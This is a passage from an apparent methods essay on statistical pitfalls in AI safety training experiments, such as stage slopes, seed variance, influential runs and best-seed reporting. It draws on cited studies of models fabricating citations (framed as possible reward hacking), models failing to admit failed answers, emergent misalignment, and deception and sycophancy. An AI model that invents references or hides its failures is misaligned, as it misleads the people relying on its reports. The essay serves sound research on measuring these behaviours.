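The assumption is doubtful for safety data in pretraining. Sam and colleagues found that the amount of intervention data did not consistently predict how safe a model was, and concluded that timing matters as well as quantity.

Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess recommend an *imputation estimator*. It works in three steps:

1. Fit the run and checkpoint dummies using only untreated checkpoints.
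2. Use them to predict how each treated checkpoint would have scored without the intervention.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual outcome, then average the differences with whatever weights suit the question.

With run C in the panel, the three estimated effects are −10, −40 and −10, and their plain average is −20. Without run C, the method can't predict the outcome at the third checkpoint and estimates only the −10 at run A's second checkpoint. Leaving the later effect unestimated is better than estimating it under a hidden assumption.

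The imputation estimator still requires two assumptions. The first is that the intervention has no effect before it starts, which is easy to accept for training because a checkpoint can't depend on data that comes after it. The second is that, without the intervention, the outcomes of all runs would have changed by the same amount from one checkpoint to the next. This is less certain for a harmful-answer rate, because a run already at 3% can't fall by another 10 points.

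A team that can rerun part of its training can estimate the effect more directly. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to produce a counterfactual checkpoint by retraining from a saved checkpoint on changed data. The team could resume run A from its first checkpoint without the safety data. The two branches would share all their training up to that point, so the difference between them would estimate the effect at every later checkpoint. The team would need to rerun only the training after the first checkpoint.

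### Training stages on a numerical scale

Developers of open models often release a checkpoint after each stage of training, so it is tempting to number the stages and fit a single slope. Naboulsi (2026) does this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* to study whether later training makes language models invent more references. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

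The study uses three cascades, which are series of checkpoints that start from one base model. Two come from the Tülu 3 project, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and one is OLMo 2, with 13 billion. Each has four stages:

- **Stage 0:** the base model after pretraining
- **Stage 1:** supervised fine-tuning (SFT)
- **Stage 2:** direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers
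- **Stage 3:** the final release

Each of the 12 checkpoints answered 900 questions under each of four prompts, which gives 43,200 answers. The questions cover US case law, medicine and other academic research. A third ask for well-known sources, a third for real but obscure sources, and a third for sources that don't exist. An answer counts as fabricated if it contains at least one fabricated citation.

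The model is a logistic regression with random effects:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{fabricated}) = \theta' x_{mq} + u_{f(m)} + v_m + w_q$$

Here $x_{mq}$ contains the stage number of checkpoint $m$, the type and subject of question $q$, and all their interactions. The terms $u$, $v$ and $w$ allow for random differences between cascades, checkpoints and questions.

The odds of fabrication rose by a factor of 2.41 per stage (95% confidence interval 1.72 to 3.39). For questions about obscure sources, the estimated rate was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% for final releases. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for these questions, because fabrication helps most when a model can't recall the source. The interaction that tests this was close to zero, with an odds ratio of 1.09 (interval 0.98 to 1.21).

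### Most of the slope comes from the two ends

To show what a stage slope measures, we can fit an ordinary linear regression to the 12 fabrication rates, with a dummy for each cascade. We can calculate this regression's weights by hand, although the paper uses a different model. In each cascade, the mean stage number is 1.5, so the stage residuals are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares add up to 5.

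| Stage | Average fabrication rate | Weight within a cascade | Share of the variation in stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.2% | −0.3 | 45% |
| SFT | 32.7% | −0.1 | 5% |
| DPO | 47.1% | +0.1 | 5% |
| Final | 47.5% | +0.3 | 45% |

The first and last checkpoints supply 90% of the variation. If we rewrite the slope in terms of the changes between stages, it becomes

$$\beta = 0.3\,(y_1 - y_0) + 0.4\,(y_2 - y_1) + 0.3\,(y_3 - y_2)$$

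The slope is 13.5 points per stage, but the three changes between stages are about 25.5, 14.3 and 0.4 points, so the slope greatly overstates the last one. Naboulsi also fitted each stage separately and reports the same pattern. Most of the rise occurs by the end of SFT, and the last two stages are indistinguishable.

A slope can even have the opposite sign to the largest change. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot followed the open model OLMo 3 through four similar stages and planted a wrong answer in the information that came with each question. The base model gave the planted answer about one time in ten. SFT nearly doubled that rate, DPO lowered it slightly, and the final model had the lowest rate of all. Because the final rate is below the base rate and the DPO rate is below the SFT rate, a slope through the four stages must be negative. A reader who saw only the slope would conclude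 that training makes the model more resistant to planted answers, and would miss the near-doubling after SFT.

It also matters that 45% of the variation comes from base models, which are the hardest to compare with the others. Naboulsi points out that they hardly cite anything, so their low fabrication rates are partly a failure to follow instructions. Only 5.3% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final release. Dividing the fabrication rates by the shares of answers with citations gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

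| Cascade | Fabrication rate in answers with citations, base | Same, final release |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 62% | 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 44% | 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48% | 48% |

In two of the three cascades, almost all of the rise comes from citing more often. This suggests that the slope mainly reflects the models' tendency to cite, and much less how often they make things up when they do. These figures are not causal estimates, because the models' own behavior determines which questions get a citation.

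The study also has no run with a different reward. Every final model went through SFT and DPO first, so the change at each stage is the effect of adding that stage after all the earlier ones, on that cascade's data. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven" and says that a proof would need an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### Thousands of answers from twelve checkpoints

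The large number of answers makes the estimates look more precise than they are. More answers give a better measurement of each checkpoint, but they don't show how another model trained in a similar way would have turned out. If checkpoints at the same stage vary with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and single answers with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, the variance of a checkpoint's measured rate is roughly

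$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n}$$

With about 3,600 answers per checkpoint, the second term contributes a standard error of at most 0.8 points. The fabrication rates of the three final models are 48.9%, 52.8% and 40.7%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. Doubling the number of answers would reduce the total variance by only about 1%.

The same thing happens with the slope. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the linear slope would be about 0.2 points. But the slopes of the three cascades are 15.2, 14.6 and 10.7, and their spread implies a standard error of 1.4 points, about seven times as large. With only three cascades, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.5 to 19.5. The rise is clearly real, but its size is uncertain. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the two Tülu cascades share a training recipe.

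In Naboulsi's study, statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size) depended heavily on the number of checkpoints. The original plan had 23 checkpoints and 97.5% power to detect the interaction. With the 12 that the study used, power fell to 73%, so the null result was weak evidence against an interaction. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, which raised power to 83%. The interaction was still not significant, and the odds ratio was now slightly below one, at 0.93.

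Asking explicitly for citations lowered the fabrication rate in all three of the original base models, for example from 17.0% to 7.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it from 47.8% to 71.7% in the new base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Naboulsi doesn't know why, and no longer claims that the request lowers fabrication in base models generally. The three original models had each answered about 900 questions under each prompt, and more answers from them would not have revealed the exception.

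### Checkpoints of the same run

The twelve checkpoints are not independent observations, because each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. A chance difference at one stage can therefore carry over to the next.

Suppose one model happens to come out of SFT with a fabrication rate 5 points higher than usual. If the difference disappears in the next stage, it affects only the SFT checkpoint, which has a weight of −0.1, and lowers the cascade's slope by 0.5 points. If it persists, it affects the last three checkpoints, whose weights add up to 0.3, and raises the slope by 1.5 points. Standard errors that assume independent checkpoints account only for a difference that disappears by the next stage.

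A random effect for each cascade doesn't fully solve this, because it allows one cascade to have higher rates than another at every stage, but not to rise faster. When Naboulsi let the effects of stage vary between cascades, the standard error of the stage coefficient grew from 0.17 to 0.28 on the log-odds scale, though the coefficient was still clearly positive. The interaction's standard error hardly changed, because the interaction compares answers to different questions from the same checkpoint, and anything that shifts all of those answers equally cancels out. But three cascades are too few to estimate so many kinds of variation, and the software flagged the larger model as degenerate.

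Saving checkpoints more often doesn't provide more independent evidence. It gives a more detailed picture of the same runs, which is useful for seeing when an effect appears, but a run that drifted upwards by chance will do so at every additional checkpoint too. (It also gives the team more checkpoints to choose from, which causes problems of its own if the choice depends on the results.)

The standard remedy in econometrics is to cluster the standard errors by run. This allows any dependence within a run but requires the runs to be independent. Clustering works poorly with only a few runs. A simpler option is to reduce each run to one number and compare those numbers across runs. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, calculates each correlation across the checkpoints of a single run and then averages over runs, giving every run equal weight. In one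 example, the correlation is positive in all 90 runs. Counting each run once, the paper concludes with 95% confidence that the correlation would be positive in at least 96% of such runs.

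## Can a single seed produce the effect?

When a sweep has only a few seeds per configuration, one unusual run can produce the whole estimated effect, even if its weight is no larger than any other run's. Suppose a team trains ten runs that are identical except for their seeds and the safety data added to five of them. All five untreated runs and four of the treated runs end with 50% harmful answers, but the fifth treated run ends at 0%. The treated runs average 40%, so the coefficient is 40 − 50 = −10 percentage points. Without the fifth treated run, it would be zero.

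We can't detect this from the outcome weights, because every treated run has a weight of 1/5 and every untreated run −1/5. To find the run driving the estimate, we need each run's *influence*, which is how much the coefficient changes when we delete that run and refit the regression.

### Deleting a run

There is an exact formula for influence, so we don't have to refit anything:

$$\beta - \beta_{(i)} = \frac{w_i\, e_i}{1 - h_i}$$

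Here $\beta_{(i)}$ is the coefficient estimated without run $i$, and $e_i$ is that run's error in the full regression. The *leverage* $h_i$ is the share of any change in a run's outcome that passes into its own fitted value. With a leverage of 0.2, raising the outcome by 10 points raises the fitted value by 2.

The formula follows from the outcome weights. Deleting a run changes the coefficient by the same amount as replacing its outcome with the value the other runs predict for it, because a run that lies on the others' fit doesn't move that fit. If the actual outcome differs from this prediction by $g_i$, the coefficient moves by $w_i g_i$. The error $e_i$ is smaller than $g_i$ because the run pulls the fit towards itself, and $e_i = (1 - h_i)\,g_i$.

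In the ten-run sweep, the prediction for the odd run from the other treated runs is 50%, so the gap is −50 and the influence is −50/5 = −10. The formula gives the same answer from an error of −40 and a leverage of 1/5. Deleting any other treated run would move the coefficient to −12.5, and deleting an untreated run would not change it.

A run can have a large influence even if its seed is ordinary. In the 14-run sweep of three model sizes, seeds made no difference, yet deleting the one treated large run moves the coefficient from −8.4 to −4. That run is the only evidence that the safety data works better in large models, so a run with large influence is worth repeating rather than discarding. In the four-run sweep with the wrong sign, every leverage is 1 and the formula is undefined, because no run's outcome can be predicted from the other three.

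An ordinary t test on the ten runs would not find the −10 significant, because the odd run also inflates the estimated noise. The coefficient is exactly one standard error from zero, however far that run falls. The team could wrongly find the effect significant by counting answers instead of runs. If each run answers 1,000 requests and the team compares 5,000 treated answers with 5,000 untreated ones, the standard error shrinks to about 1 point, and the same −10 appears highly significant.

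### Twenty retrainings of one recipe

Real runs can vary almost as widely as the made-up ones. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model that fails at a problem admits it. In the main task, Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest reports of failure. Then they applied 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

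Across 20 reinforcement learning runs with different seeds, the share of problems solved ranged from 34.0% to 49.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Failure disclosure, the share of failed attempts in which the model admits failure, ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. Each run included 480 attempts, so measurement error explains little of the spread.

Before the reinforcement learning, the model disclosed 67.7% of its failures. Ten runs ended above that rate and ten below it, so a team with a single run could have concluded about as easily that this training makes models more honest as that it makes them less honest. The average over the 20 runs is 62.8%, a drop of 5 points with a standard error of about 4.

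Accuracy doesn't identify the unusual runs, since the correlation between solving and disclosing was about −0.03. Early checkpoints don't help much either, because the runs' ranking at step 150 barely predicted their ranking at step 300.

The spread was even wider in some other settings. Disclosure ranged from 7.2% to 90.3% in 20 runs of an OLMo model, and from 0% to 98.6% when the Qwen model learned to find shortest paths. But disclosure stayed between 67.3% and 81.4% in eight runs with another algorithm, PPO, and small tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the large spread either.

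A behaviour seems to vary by chance between training runs when nothing in the data or the reward specifies it. Feng and colleagues tested this with the phrase "Thanks for the question." When half the fine-tuning examples contained it for no discernible reason, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs. In another version, a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, and 19 of the 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. This is a problem for safety research, which often studies side effects that the training objective doesn't specify.

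### The same seed can give a different run

Training runs with the same seed can still produce very different results. Feng and colleagues trained with one seed and the same batches of 32 answers, but had the hardware process each batch in pieces of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. All six versions would give the same gradient in exact arithmetic, but they round differently, and the final disclosure rate ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. Five repeats with identical settings matched bit for bit, while switching to another type of GPU changed the rate from 78.7% to 20.4%.

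Runs can also diverge late. The researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150, including the optimizer and the order of the remaining data, and continued it ten times from that point. Only the random sampling of the model's later answers differed. Disclosure at step 300 ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%. This was the widest range in eight such tests, half of which tracked a neutral phrase instead of an admission. The median standard deviation was 10 percentage points.

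These results weaken the case for pairing a treated and an untreated run with the same seed. Pairing helps if the shared seed makes the two runs have similar results, but the intervention changes the calculations from the first affected step. In two of the paper's experiments, with 15 and 20 pairs, the 95% intervals for the average difference in disclosure were about ±17 and ±10 points. Unrelated runs with a standard deviation of 18.5 points would give about ±14 and ±12, so the matched seeds seem to have added little precision.

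Those two experiments followed up a pilot with three pairs. When an answer fails, reinforcement learning can make every part of it less likely, including an honest admission at the end. The pilot exempted the admission from this penalty. Disclosure rose in all three pairs, by 19 points on average, with an interval that excluded zero. In the larger experiments the average rise was about 5 points, and neither interval excluded zero. The pilot may have detected a small real effect, but its estimate from three seeds was far too large.

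### An intervention that changes the spread

A coefficient compares averages, so it can miss an intervention that mainly makes runs more alike. Feng and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, applied only to failed answers in the correct format, which they call *reference anchoring*. Across 20 matched pairs of runs, it cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 18.9 to 8.9 points. The 97.5% interval for the ratio of the two standard deviations is 0.24 to 0.80. (The 18.9 differs slightly from the 18.5 above because they sampled new answers.)

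With anchoring, average disclosure rose from 62.6% to 68.4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. A regression on these runs would give anchoring an unremarkable coefficient of about +6. Anchoring also lowered the solve rate by 6 points. Slower learning explains some of the narrower spread between runs, since the unanchored runs had a standard deviation of 13.9 points at an earlier checkpoint with a similar solve rate.

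### How many seeds does an effect need?

The standard deviation across runs tells a team how many seeds to plan for. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$ in both groups, the number of runs needed in each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

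With the spreads that Feng and colleagues report for disclosure, this gives:

| Setting | Standard deviation | Runs per group, 10-point effect | Runs per group, 20-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 18.5 | 54 | 14 |
| Same, with anchoring | 8.9 | 13 | 4 |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 25.5 | 103 | 26 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 28.1 | 124 | 31 |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 34.9 | 192 | 48 |

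These figures are rough because the formula slightly understates the size of the smallest groups and 20 runs don't determine a standard deviation precisely. For the first row, a 10-point effect could plausibly require about 31 to 115 runs per group. For the solve rate, four would be enough. A team that chose its number of seeds based on accuracy would have far too few to study disclosure.

If the standard deviation across runs is 18.5 points, one treated and one untreated run will differ by 21 points on average even if the intervention does nothing. This is a useful comparison for expensive experiments with one run per configuration. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices by 36 points, which would be only 1.4 standard deviations of the gap between two runs if pretraining varied as much. Pretraining may well vary less than this kind of reinforcement learning,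 and a second model trained on the same documents had a similarly low rate of misaligned choices, which is further evidence against a lucky seed.

### When a few seeds are enough

Ordinary fine-tuning can be much more consistent across seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the widest range over five seeds was 9 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness well above the starting model's level for both models and both datasets, so a couple of seeds would have shown the direction. Five seeds were barely enough to show the smaller effect of sampling answers at a higher temperature, which makes them more random. Average harmfulness rose in the Llama models, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with one seed could have concluded the opposite.

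Two seeds can show that a result depends on the seed, but they are rarely enough to measure how much. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each, and compared alignment scores on a ten-point scale. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a significant difference with both seeds. Three more showed one with only one of the seeds, so a single-seed study could have classified them either way.

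The count of 2 in 12 depends on a significance threshold as well as on the models. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 and 2.06 points worse after insecure code, and only the larger difference was significant. Its average difference of 1.5 points is larger than that of Qwen3-235B, which scored 1.02 and 1.21 points worse and counts as consistent. A significance test within one seed can account only for variation between answers, because it compares just one insecure model with one secure model.

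If we use the seeds as the unit instead, DeepSeek-V3.1's average difference is 3.74 points, or 5.5 times its standard error. With only two seeds, a t test requires a ratio of 12.7 for significance. None of the five models reaches that, mainly because there are so few seeds.

The timing also varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A stopping point chosen from the first seed would have been too late for the second.

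Seed variation can also differ between the treated and untreated groups. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained image generators on data with no images flagged as unsafe and on data with 1.2% unsafe images. They used five training seeds for each dataset and generated images from every model with five sampling seeds. These are the average shares of unsafe images for each training seed:

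| Training seed | No unsafe training images | 1.2% unsafe training images |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| 137 | 14.5% | 21.6% |
| 314 | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| 789 | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| 1331 | 19.3% | 22.0% |

The training seed accounts for 55% of the variance in the first group and 6% in the second. Any runs with new seeds should therefore mostly use the filtered data, where the results are less certain.

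Friedrich and colleagues treat all 25 measurements as independent and give a 95% interval of 16.7% to 18.8% for the filtered data. If the five training runs are the unit of analysis instead, the interval widens to between 15.3% and 20.1%. It still doesn't overlap with the other group's interval of 21.6% to 22.0%.

No single seed produces this effect. Deleting the most influential run, seed 137 without unsafe images, reduces the estimated effect of the unsafe images from 4.1 to 3.3 points. In both groups, the first row of the 25 published rates is identical to the first column, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out that row and column still gives an effect of 3.8 points.

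### Seeds that share a parent

Repeating only the last stage of training is much cheaper than starting again, but the repeats then share everything that happened earlier. Such seeds are *nested* within the parent model. If chance in the earlier stage has standard deviation $\sigma_p$ and chance in the last stage $\sigma_c$, the average over $k$ parents with $m$ repeats each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{km}$$

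Suppose both standard deviations are 10 points. Five repeats from one parent give a standard error of 11.0, and more repeats can't bring it below 10. Five parents with one repeat each give a standard error of 6.3.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had to make this compromise in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They used midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, to teach models a motive through synthetic documents. The models then learned to assign crews to trading voyages from examples in which following a charter of rules and minimizing cost led to the same choice. The researchers tested which motive the models followed when the two conflicted. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of choices after midtraining on it, compared with 37% after midtraining on unrelated text.

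Most of these results come from one training seed per combination. As a check, Baines and colleagues repeated the final fine-tuning several times from the same midtrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma models. This measures $\sigma_c$ but not $\sigma_p$, even though midtraining is the intervention under study.

The control models offer a rough substitute for repeated seeds. Four versions of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were midtrained on different amounts of unrelated text. They followed the charter in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of conflicts, with no clear trend as the amount of text increased. The standard deviation of these rates is about 8 points, which suggests how much the whole process varies by chance. The 53-point effect in GLM-4.5-Air is probably not due to chance, if that model varies by a similar amount. But the smallest dose of charter documents raised the Gemma model's rate by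 only 8 points over its control, which could easily be noise.

Sharing a parent helps when the intervention starts after the runs split. Feng and colleagues took ten anchored runs at step 150 and continued each one eight times, four with anchoring left on and four with it turned off. Differences between parents can't bias that comparison because each parent appears equally often in both groups. The standard deviation among runs from the same parent was 6.5 points with anchoring and 13.8 without.

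### Dropping the most influential runs

Deleting runs one at a time can fail to reveal that an effect comes from two odd seeds. If two of the five treated runs in the ten-run sweep had ended at 0%, the coefficient would be −20. Deleting one of them would leave −12.5, so the effect would look fairly robust, but deleting both would leave zero.

Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager developed a test for whether a few observations drive a result in a large dataset. It approximates each observation's influence, ranks the observations, and searches for the smallest group whose removal would change the result's sign or significance. If removing a tiny fraction of the data would do so, the conclusion may not hold in a slightly different population.

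The approximation works well when each observation has little leverage, which is rarely true in a small sweep. For a regression, it uses $w_i e_i$ without dividing by $1 - h_i$. In the original ten-run sweep this gives −8 for the odd run, so the test would predict a coefficient of −2 after that run is removed, when the correct value is zero. An exact check of a small sweep takes little compute. Fourteen runs have only 91 pairs, and a computer can refit the regression without each pair almost instantly.

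Interpreting the result is harder. Removing one run out of ten discards 10% of the data, and in a sweep with one run per configuration it also removes a configuration. Deleting the runs that most favour an effect will shrink the estimate even when the effect is real. Passing the test is also weak evidence for an effect. In the three-pair pilot on shielding admissions, disclosure rose in every pair, so the average would have stayed positive whichever pair the researchers dropped, but the larger experiments found no clear effect.

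Adding more runs is a better remedy. Feng and colleagues first tested anchoring on a 7-billion-parameter model with 11 pairs. The estimate showed narrowing whichever pair they left out, but for four of the 11 omissions, the interval included the possibility of no narrowing. They then fixed a plan for eight more pairs with the same settings. With all 19 pairs combined, the interval ruled out that possibility whichever pair they left out.

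### Importance scores for settings

Tools that rank hyperparameters, the settings of a training procedure, can look like another way to find what drives a result. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. The simplest version takes a default configuration and a tuned one, and measures performance for every combination of their settings. A setting's score is its average contribution over all possible orders of switching the settings from default to tuned.

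Tice and colleagues' four models are a small example. The filter lowers the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points if it comes first and by about zero if it comes after the documents, so its score is −7. The documents lower the rate by 36 points if they come first and by 22 if they come after the filter, so their score is −29. The two scores add up to the full 36-point drop.

In a balanced two-by-two design like this one, the Shapley scores equal the regression's coefficients for the filter and the documents, but they divide the drop between settings, not between runs. Given the same four rates, the scores would be the same whether each rate came from one seed or fifty. Another version of HyperSHAP uses the best performance over all configurations to score how much tuning can achieve, so a lucky seed could raise a setting's score. To see how much the filter's −7 depends on chance, we have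 to look at the individual runs. Each of the four models has a weight of 1/2 or −1/2 in that score, so if another seed had made one model's rate 20 points higher, the filter's score would have changed by 10 points.

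## Where do real sweeps depart from random assignment?

Real sweeps depart from random assignment mostly because teams look at results before the work is finished. Early results influence which configurations get the intervention, when a run stops and which runs appear in the paper. Any of these choices can create an apparent effect where there is none or hide a real one, and the regression weights often look the same either way. Comparisons of models that different developers trained for their own purposes have a further problem, because nobody assigned the interventions.

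### Reporting the best seed

Suppose safety data has no effect, and the harmful-answer rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. A team trains five runs with the data and one without, then reports only the best treated run. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the best of $k$ runs beats the average by $m_k$ standard deviations, where

$$m_k = k \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{k-1}\, dz$$

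Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. For five runs $m_k$ is 1.163, so the reported run ends on average 11.6 points below the untreated one, a difference that a reader would take for a large benefit.

| Runs the team chooses from | Average lead over a single run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
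| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |
| 150 | 26.5 points |

The weights can't reveal this. The paper contains one treated and one untreated run, with weights of 1 and −1, and the weights would be the same if the team had never trained the other four. Choosing the best seed changes only the outcomes, which don't enter the weights. If selection shifts the outcome of run $i$ by $b_i$ on average, it shifts the coefficient by

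$$\sum_i w_i b_i$$

In the 14-run sweep, the treated large run has a weight of 3/11. If it were the best of five seeds, the coefficient would be 3.2 points too low on average. The same selection in a very large run would not change the coefficient, because those runs have zero weight. A reader can calculate this bias only if the team discloses how many seeds it tried.

Reporting the best of five in both groups removes the bias if the two groups are equally variable, but they may not be. In the matched pairs that Feng and colleagues trained, the spread of disclosure rates between seeds was roughly half as large with reference anchoring, and the average was slightly higher. By the formula, the best of five would average about 85% without anchoring and 79% with it. A team that compared the best of five from each group would usually conclude that anchoring makes models less honest.

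Choosing the best checkpoint of a run has a similar but usually smaller effect, because checkpoints of one run resemble each other. If their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, the lead shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With ten checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8, the lead falls from 15.4 points to 6.9.

Small test sets also leave a lot of room for luck. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains a household-planning agent to avoid hazards such as leaving a stove on. When the agent does something unsafe, the method returns the simulation to the step that caused the problem, gets a safe action from the same agent, and trains on the pair. The share of tasks the agent completed safely on IS-Bench rose from 3.1% to 28.1%, compared with 21.9% from simply imitating safe examples.

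Those three rates match 1, 9 and 7 tasks out of 32, so the lead over imitation is probably two tasks. With 32 tasks and a true rate near 25%, the standard error is almost 8 points. A team choosing among five equally good checkpoints on such a test could gain up to 9 points from luck in the evaluation alone. That could explain the lead over imitation, but it is far too small to explain the 25-point gain over the untrained agent.

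Lee and colleagues also tested the agents on two new variants of the benchmark. Paired training raised safe completion from 5.1% to 35.5% with distracting objects added, and from 4.8% to 46.9% with different target objects. The gain over the untrained agent is therefore well supported. But imitation reached 34.7% and 43.4% on these variants, so it remains uncertain whether paired training is better than imitation.

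### More tuning for the new method than for the baseline

A team usually spends more effort on its new method than on the baseline. It may try five learning rates with the safety data but only the default rate without it. If the choice of learning rate changes the harmful-answer rate as much as the seeds did above, the best of the five will again lead by 11.6 points.

This error is harder to detect than a lucky seed because a lead that came from a better learning rate remains when the team repeats the winning run with new seeds. The improvement is real, but the regression credits it to the wrong cause. Controlling for the learning rate doesn't help if every untreated run used the default and every reported treated run used another value, because treatment and learning rate then coincide.

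A recent comparison of AI agents with human researchers shows how much the number of attempts can matter. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. As a baseline, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method.

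On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several searches, while methods from six researchers closed 20% on average. Most of this 65-point difference comes from comparing the best of about 150 attempts per search with an average over single attempts. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that that proposal closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

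Even comparing the agents' best result with the researchers' best isn't quite fair, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also point out that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is a maximum over noisy scores.

The size of that bias depends on how much the methods really differ. Suppose the scores contain noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the true quality of the methods varies with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The winner's score then overstates its quality by about

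$$m_k\, \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

If the noise is 3 points and 150 methods are equally good, the winner's score is 8 points too high. If the methods' true quality varies by 10 points, the winner's score is only 2.3 points too high, because its lead then comes mostly from quality rather than noise. The agents' methods clearly differed in quality, so I expect the bias to be modest.

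### Trying the intervention where it looks promising

Teams often test an idea first on the configuration that has worked best so far. Suppose a team trains four configurations without safety data, then adds the data to the one with the lowest harmful-answer rate. How this choice affects the estimate depends on why that configuration had the lowest rate.

If the treated run's configuration is better than the others, comparing that run with all four untreated ones attributes the configuration's advantage to the safety data. Adding a dummy for each configuration solves this, because the regression then compares the treated run only with the same configuration without the data.

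But if the four configurations are equally good and one had a lucky seed, the dummies cause the bias. The best of four runs is on average 10.3 points below the true rate. A new run with useless safety data will on average be at the true rate, so the coefficient will average +10.3. The other three untreated runs could have corrected this, but they have zero weight because nobody treated their configurations. Without the dummies, the coefficient would be zero on average.

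The outcome weights are the same in both situations. To tell the situations apart, the team would have to train the winning configuration again without the data.

Choosing configurations with much room to improve has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model already scored above 0.9 or below 0.05, then chose the remaining model with the most room to improve. A model can score poorly partly by chance, and if the same measurement serves as its baseline, its score will improve somewhat without any intervention.

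The effect is probably small in this case. The benchmarks average about 200 test examples each, so a score averaged over four of them has a standard error of just under 2 points. The lowest of five equally good models would score about 2 points below its true level, whereas the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

The larger issue is that the result may apply only to models like those tested. An intervention that removes much of the sycophancy in an unusually sycophantic model may do less for an average one, even if every measurement is accurate.

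### Stopping when the result is good enough

If a team keeps training until a model reaches a safety target, the final harmful-answer rate says little about the intervention, because nearly every run ends close to the target. The useful outcome is the amount of training each run needed. This is the approach of Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, which asks whether larger models are harder to align. The paper defines the *alignment burden* of a risk as the effort a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed target, and assumes that it follows a power law:

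$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

Here $N$ is the model's size and $r$ is the kind of risk. An exponent below 1 means the burden grows more slowly than the model. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, so the exponent is a regression coefficient with one weight for each model.

Measuring the effort needed to reach a target has its own bias, because each additional check gives a run another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the target is a harmful-answer rate below 10%, the team checks it with 200 requests, and the true rate has stalled at 12%. Each check has about a 16% chance of showing a rate below 10%. After five checks with fresh requests, the team will have recorded a success in nearly 60% of such runs, though none of the models has reached the target.

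If this makes the measured burden too low by the same factor at every size, the exponent stays the same, because the weights sum to zero. The exponent changes if the error is larger at some sizes than at others. Canale's pilot study used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In a simple fit with one point for each of the seven sizes in that range, the 72-billion model would have a weight of 0.30 for each tenfold change in its burden, so halving the measured burden at that size alone would lower the exponent by 0.09.

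The pilot's sycophancy result shows how much the largest model size can affect the exponent, which fell from 0.89 to 0.83 when two more seeds were added at 72 billion parameters. In the same simple fit, a drop of that size implies that the largest model's average burden fell by over a third with the new seeds. Canale reports both exponents and classifies the exponent as undetermined in either case. The new seeds can't measure how much chance in pretraining matters, because there is only one pretrained Qwen2.5 model of that size.

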